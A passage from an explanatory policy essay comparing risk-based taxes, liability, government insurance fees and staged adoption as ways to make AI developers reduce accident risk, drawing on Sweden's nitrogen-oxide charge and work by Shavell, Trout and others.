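So a tax based on a rough measure of risk can reduce accidents more than a tax on an exact count of tokens. In this example, tests that detected only about 6% of the danger would reduce the chance of an accident as much as the token tax does. However, a score that was right on average but didn't change when a developer made its model safer would encourage no more care than the token tax does.

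### Gaming the measure

A developer could also lower its score without lowering the risk, for instance by training its model on questions like those in the test. Suppose the tests detect all of the danger, but each dollar spent on this coaching lowers the score twice as fast as a dollar spent on real safety. The developer would then spend about $92 million on coaching and nothing on safety. Its measured chance of an accident would be 0.25%, while the real chance would still be 10%. If coaching were half as effective as real safety work, the developer would spend nothing on it.

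The design of the tests therefore matters as much as the tax rate. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for models that do well on standard safety tests, but warn that companies might pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much. They also expect companies to avoid sharp thresholds by relabelling their products, splitting themselves up or staying just below the line. Secret tests run by an independent laboratory would make it harder to train models just to pass. A government could also tax any developer that refused testing as if its model were as dangerous as possible, which would cost the developer $1 billion in the example.

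### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Sweden has had a tax of this kind since 1992. Power stations and factories that burn fuel release nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs and acidify lakes. Emissions depend on how a plant runs its furnace, so officials cannot calculate them reliably from the fuel it buys. Sweden therefore required large plants to install meters and charged them 40 kronor per kilogram of nitrogen oxides, raising the charge to 50 kronor in 2008.

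The government keeps a small part of the money to run the scheme and returns the rest to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce. In 2024 the charge came to about 573 million kronor and the refund was 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025). A plant that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours that year therefore received 861,000 kronor. If it emitted 10,000 kilograms, it paid 500,000 kronor and gained 361,000 overall, while a plant with the same output that emitted 30,000 kilograms paid 1.5 million and lost 639,000.

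*Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) reports that emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years and by half by 2007. About a third of the early reductions cost the plants little or nothing, because operators just adjusted how they burned fuel. Total emissions from the plants in the scheme stayed at roughly 15,000 tonnes a year, while their energy output rose by 77%, partly because the scheme expanded to smaller plants.

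The charge was not the only pressure on these plants, because Sweden had begun setting individual emission limits in 1988. As a rough comparison, industry's emissions from burning fuel have halved since 1990, while its emissions from other industrial processes, which the charge does not cover, have fallen by only about 18%. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency suggests that the lack of an incentive may explain the difference, though process emissions may also be harder to cut. In 2024 emissions per unit of energy were about 57% below their original level but no lower than in 2014.

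Sweden also guards against bad measurement by making plants that break the metering rules report a calculated figure, which is higher than their meters would show. In 2024, 19 of the 288 plants broke some of the rules, mostly by missing monthly checks on their instruments. As plants cut nitrogen oxides, they released more of some other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia. In the first years, this side effect made up about 23% of the scheme's total cost. A risk charge on AI could similarly lead developers to reduce the dangers that are tested and neglect the rest.

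A refund would make a risk charge easier for AI developers to accept, but it works best with many small payers. When a plant cuts its emissions, it also shrinks the pool that funds its own refund. In Sweden this hardly matters, since no owner has ever produced more than 12% of the energy. If five equal AI developers shared the refunds, each would get back a fifth of whatever it paid, so a perfect risk charge would lead each to spend $139 million on safety instead of $150 million. A developer with 60% of the market would spend only $104 million.

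The refund also removes most of the pressure to produce less. A plant with average emissions per unit of energy pays nothing overall, however much energy it produces. If a government refunded a risk charge to developers based on how many tokens they processed, they would have good reason to make each token safer but little reason to process fewer.

### Taxes that raise money

Most current American proposals to tax AI have aims other than correcting harmful behaviour. Faivre and Cen distinguish corrective taxes from those that share out AI's gains and those that pay for oversight.

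- Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund.
- Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed an American Equity Fund to distribute the gains from owning AI capital, and OpenAI revived the idea in a recent policy paper.
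- Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that pays attention to data centres' energy use. Her office gave Faivre and Cen comments on their paper.
- Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

Warren's and Virginia's plans could correct a harm because they put a price on electricity. As Faivre and Cen describe them, none of the five plans would charge a developer less for running its agents more safely. A one-time tax cannot influence what a company does afterwards. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would lose money when regulators were strict with them, which might make the government more lenient.

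Taxes that pay for oversight could indirectly make developers more careful. Congress allowed up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. A 0.1% tax on Anthropic's revenue alone, at its third-quarter 2026 rate, would raise nearly seven times as much. Better tests would also make a risk charge more practical later.

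A tax could get through the Senate with fewer votes than a liability law. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, but it can pass taxes by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. But the companies that would pay the tax have more lobbyists than the people it would help, so Faivre and Cen expect pressure for exemptions and a narrow tax base.

### Why carbon is easier to tax

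A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a carbon tax can charge every emitter the same rate. Weil prefers liability for AI, partly because AI's harms are easier to trace than those of climate change. Weil also says a tax on AI would be hard to set, because nobody can easily measure how much danger a given training run or release adds. Estimates of the damage from carbon are uncertain too. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost at about $190 a tonne, almost four times the figure the government had been using. But estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

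In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2010) assumes that a tax can depend only on how much of an activity someone does, and that lawsuits make injurers pay for the actual harm but are not always brought. Suppose developers A and B each process 500 trillion tokens, with expected harm of $100 million from A and $900 million from B. A tax based on the average harm would be $1 per million tokens, so each would pay $500 million. If each release earned $600 million, both developers would go ahead, even though B's expected harm exceeds its earnings by $300 million.

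Lawsuits would treat the two developers differently without an official having to estimate the danger. B would hold back its release if victims could expect to recover more than two-thirds of their losses, and would go ahead, as it would under the tax, if they could expect less. Shavell proves more generally that liability beats the tax when the chance of a lawsuit is above some threshold. He thinks taxes may work better for air pollution, where each unit does similar harm and victims rarely know whom to sue, and that liability may work better for most other accidents.

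He also finds that courts should make injurers who are sued pay for all of the harm, and that the tax should cover only the expected harm that escapes lawsuits. In the worked example, if victims recovered a tenth of their losses, the developer would spend $35 million on safety and the expected harm would be $500 million. The developer would expect to pay $50 million in damages, so the tax should be $450 million. The tax would stop releases that were not worth the risk, but it would not raise safety spending. If the government instead charged for risk, using tests that detected half of the danger, the developer would expect to pay for 60% of the harm and would spend about $124 million on safety.

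### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards?

Like a safety rule, a risk charge requires officials to judge the danger before anyone is hurt. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives four tests for choosing between safety rules and liability.

Developers know far more about their models than officials do. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to developers. In the few areas where the government may know more, such as biological weapons, it makes sense for officials to set rules.

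A tax on expected harm is much easier for a developer to pay than damages after a disaster. Large developers could pay for the break-ins of 2026 many times over, but not for a disaster costing $5 trillion. In the worked example, a developer that spent $150 million on safety would owe $50 million in tax, while the accident itself would cost $10 billion.

Victims of small break-ins rarely have enough at stake to sue, and victims of AI-assisted fraud often cannot identify the developer whose model was used. This favours rules or a tax over liability for both kinds of harm.

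Liability costs little to run until someone is hurt, while a tax requires officials to inspect everyone. Once lawsuits start, though, several estimates suggest that on average they cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives (Shavell, *Liability for Accidents*, 2008). Sweden's environmental agency spent about 11 million kronor running its emissions charge in 2024, or 2% of the charge, though the plants also had to pay for their meters. For thousands of small, similar incidents, a standard charge would probably be cheaper than thousands of lawsuits.

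No single instrument passes all four tests for AI. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and injurers sometimes escape lawsuits or cannot pay. For AI agents, a rule could require the usual safeguards before any experiment on the open internet. Liability would then give developers a reason to take precautions that the rule did not mention.

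### The state as insurer

The ability to pay matters most for disasters that no private insurer could cover. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government insure developers against such disasters in return for a fee. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pay the fee for each training run, and its size would depend on experts' estimates of how likely a disaster was. Trout says the fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax.

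The model in the punitive damages example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so its fee would be $100 million. If a precaution led the experts to halve their estimate of that chance, the developer would save $50 million.

Officials would survey independent experts and the developers rather than estimate the probabilities themselves, and would pay respondents using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of experts said the chance of disaster was above 1%, but the respondents had expected only 15% to say so, those 30% would score well. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own view is more common than others think it is. Because of this tendency, each respondent expects to score best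 by answering honestly.

Developers would still want to understate the danger of their own models. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its fee, making sure most respondents have no stake in the result, and fining those who collude. Even so, the scoring rewards honesty, not accuracy, so the fee would leave out any danger that nearly all the experts had overlooked.

A more serious problem is that the fee may not reward care. Trout criticises the fees that the American government once charged for insuring nuclear plants, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power and gave its operator no reason to run it more carefully. Yet he recommends basing his own fee on the computing power used in training. In his sample survey question, experts would estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Two developers that used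 the same amount would then pay the same fee, even if only one had tested its model properly. He also mentions individual fees, which could reward care if the experts knew what precautions each developer had taken.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the formula Trout favours, if four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million in total. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the project would receive only that $4 million. This would give developers more reason to pay for research that also helps their rivals.

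Tran warns that schemes like this can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* counters that a government that promises cover in advance can demand premiums, better security and more openness in return. Trout adds that governments already carry much of this risk for free, because they cannot credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or a critical industry. None of these arguments applies to human extinction, which would leave no government to pay and nobody to receive the money, so the fee for that risk would be purely a tax.

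### Slowing down while the risks are unknown

A tax could also give society time to learn how dangerous AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that could make many industries more productive but might also do great damage, and assume that society learns about the danger over time. They find that society should generally adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

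Suppose using AI to run a country's power grid would be worth $1 billion a year, but there is a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $50 billion of damage in the first year. A year of small trials would reveal the flaw. Waiting would cost $1 billion and avoid an expected loss of $2.5 billion, so it would be better to wait. If the flaw would cause only $10 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $500 million, and it would be better to start at once.

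A single token tax could not distinguish between low-risk and high-risk uses, because it would charge the same for summarising a recipe as for controlling a power station. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, taxes that differ between industries can produce the best pace of adoption. If such taxes are impractical, the government can still improve the outcome by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk of disaster is low enough.

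Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are more doubtful about taxes because developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, and a regulator cannot see what each one believes. A tax that would make a worried developer wait might not stop an optimistic one that expected to cause no harm and so owe no tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommend that the regulator decide whether a developer may release its model immediately or must first test it with a limited group. After a test, the regulator would use the results to approve the release or withdraw the model. This would require the power to block releases, which no American regulator currently has over AI models in general.
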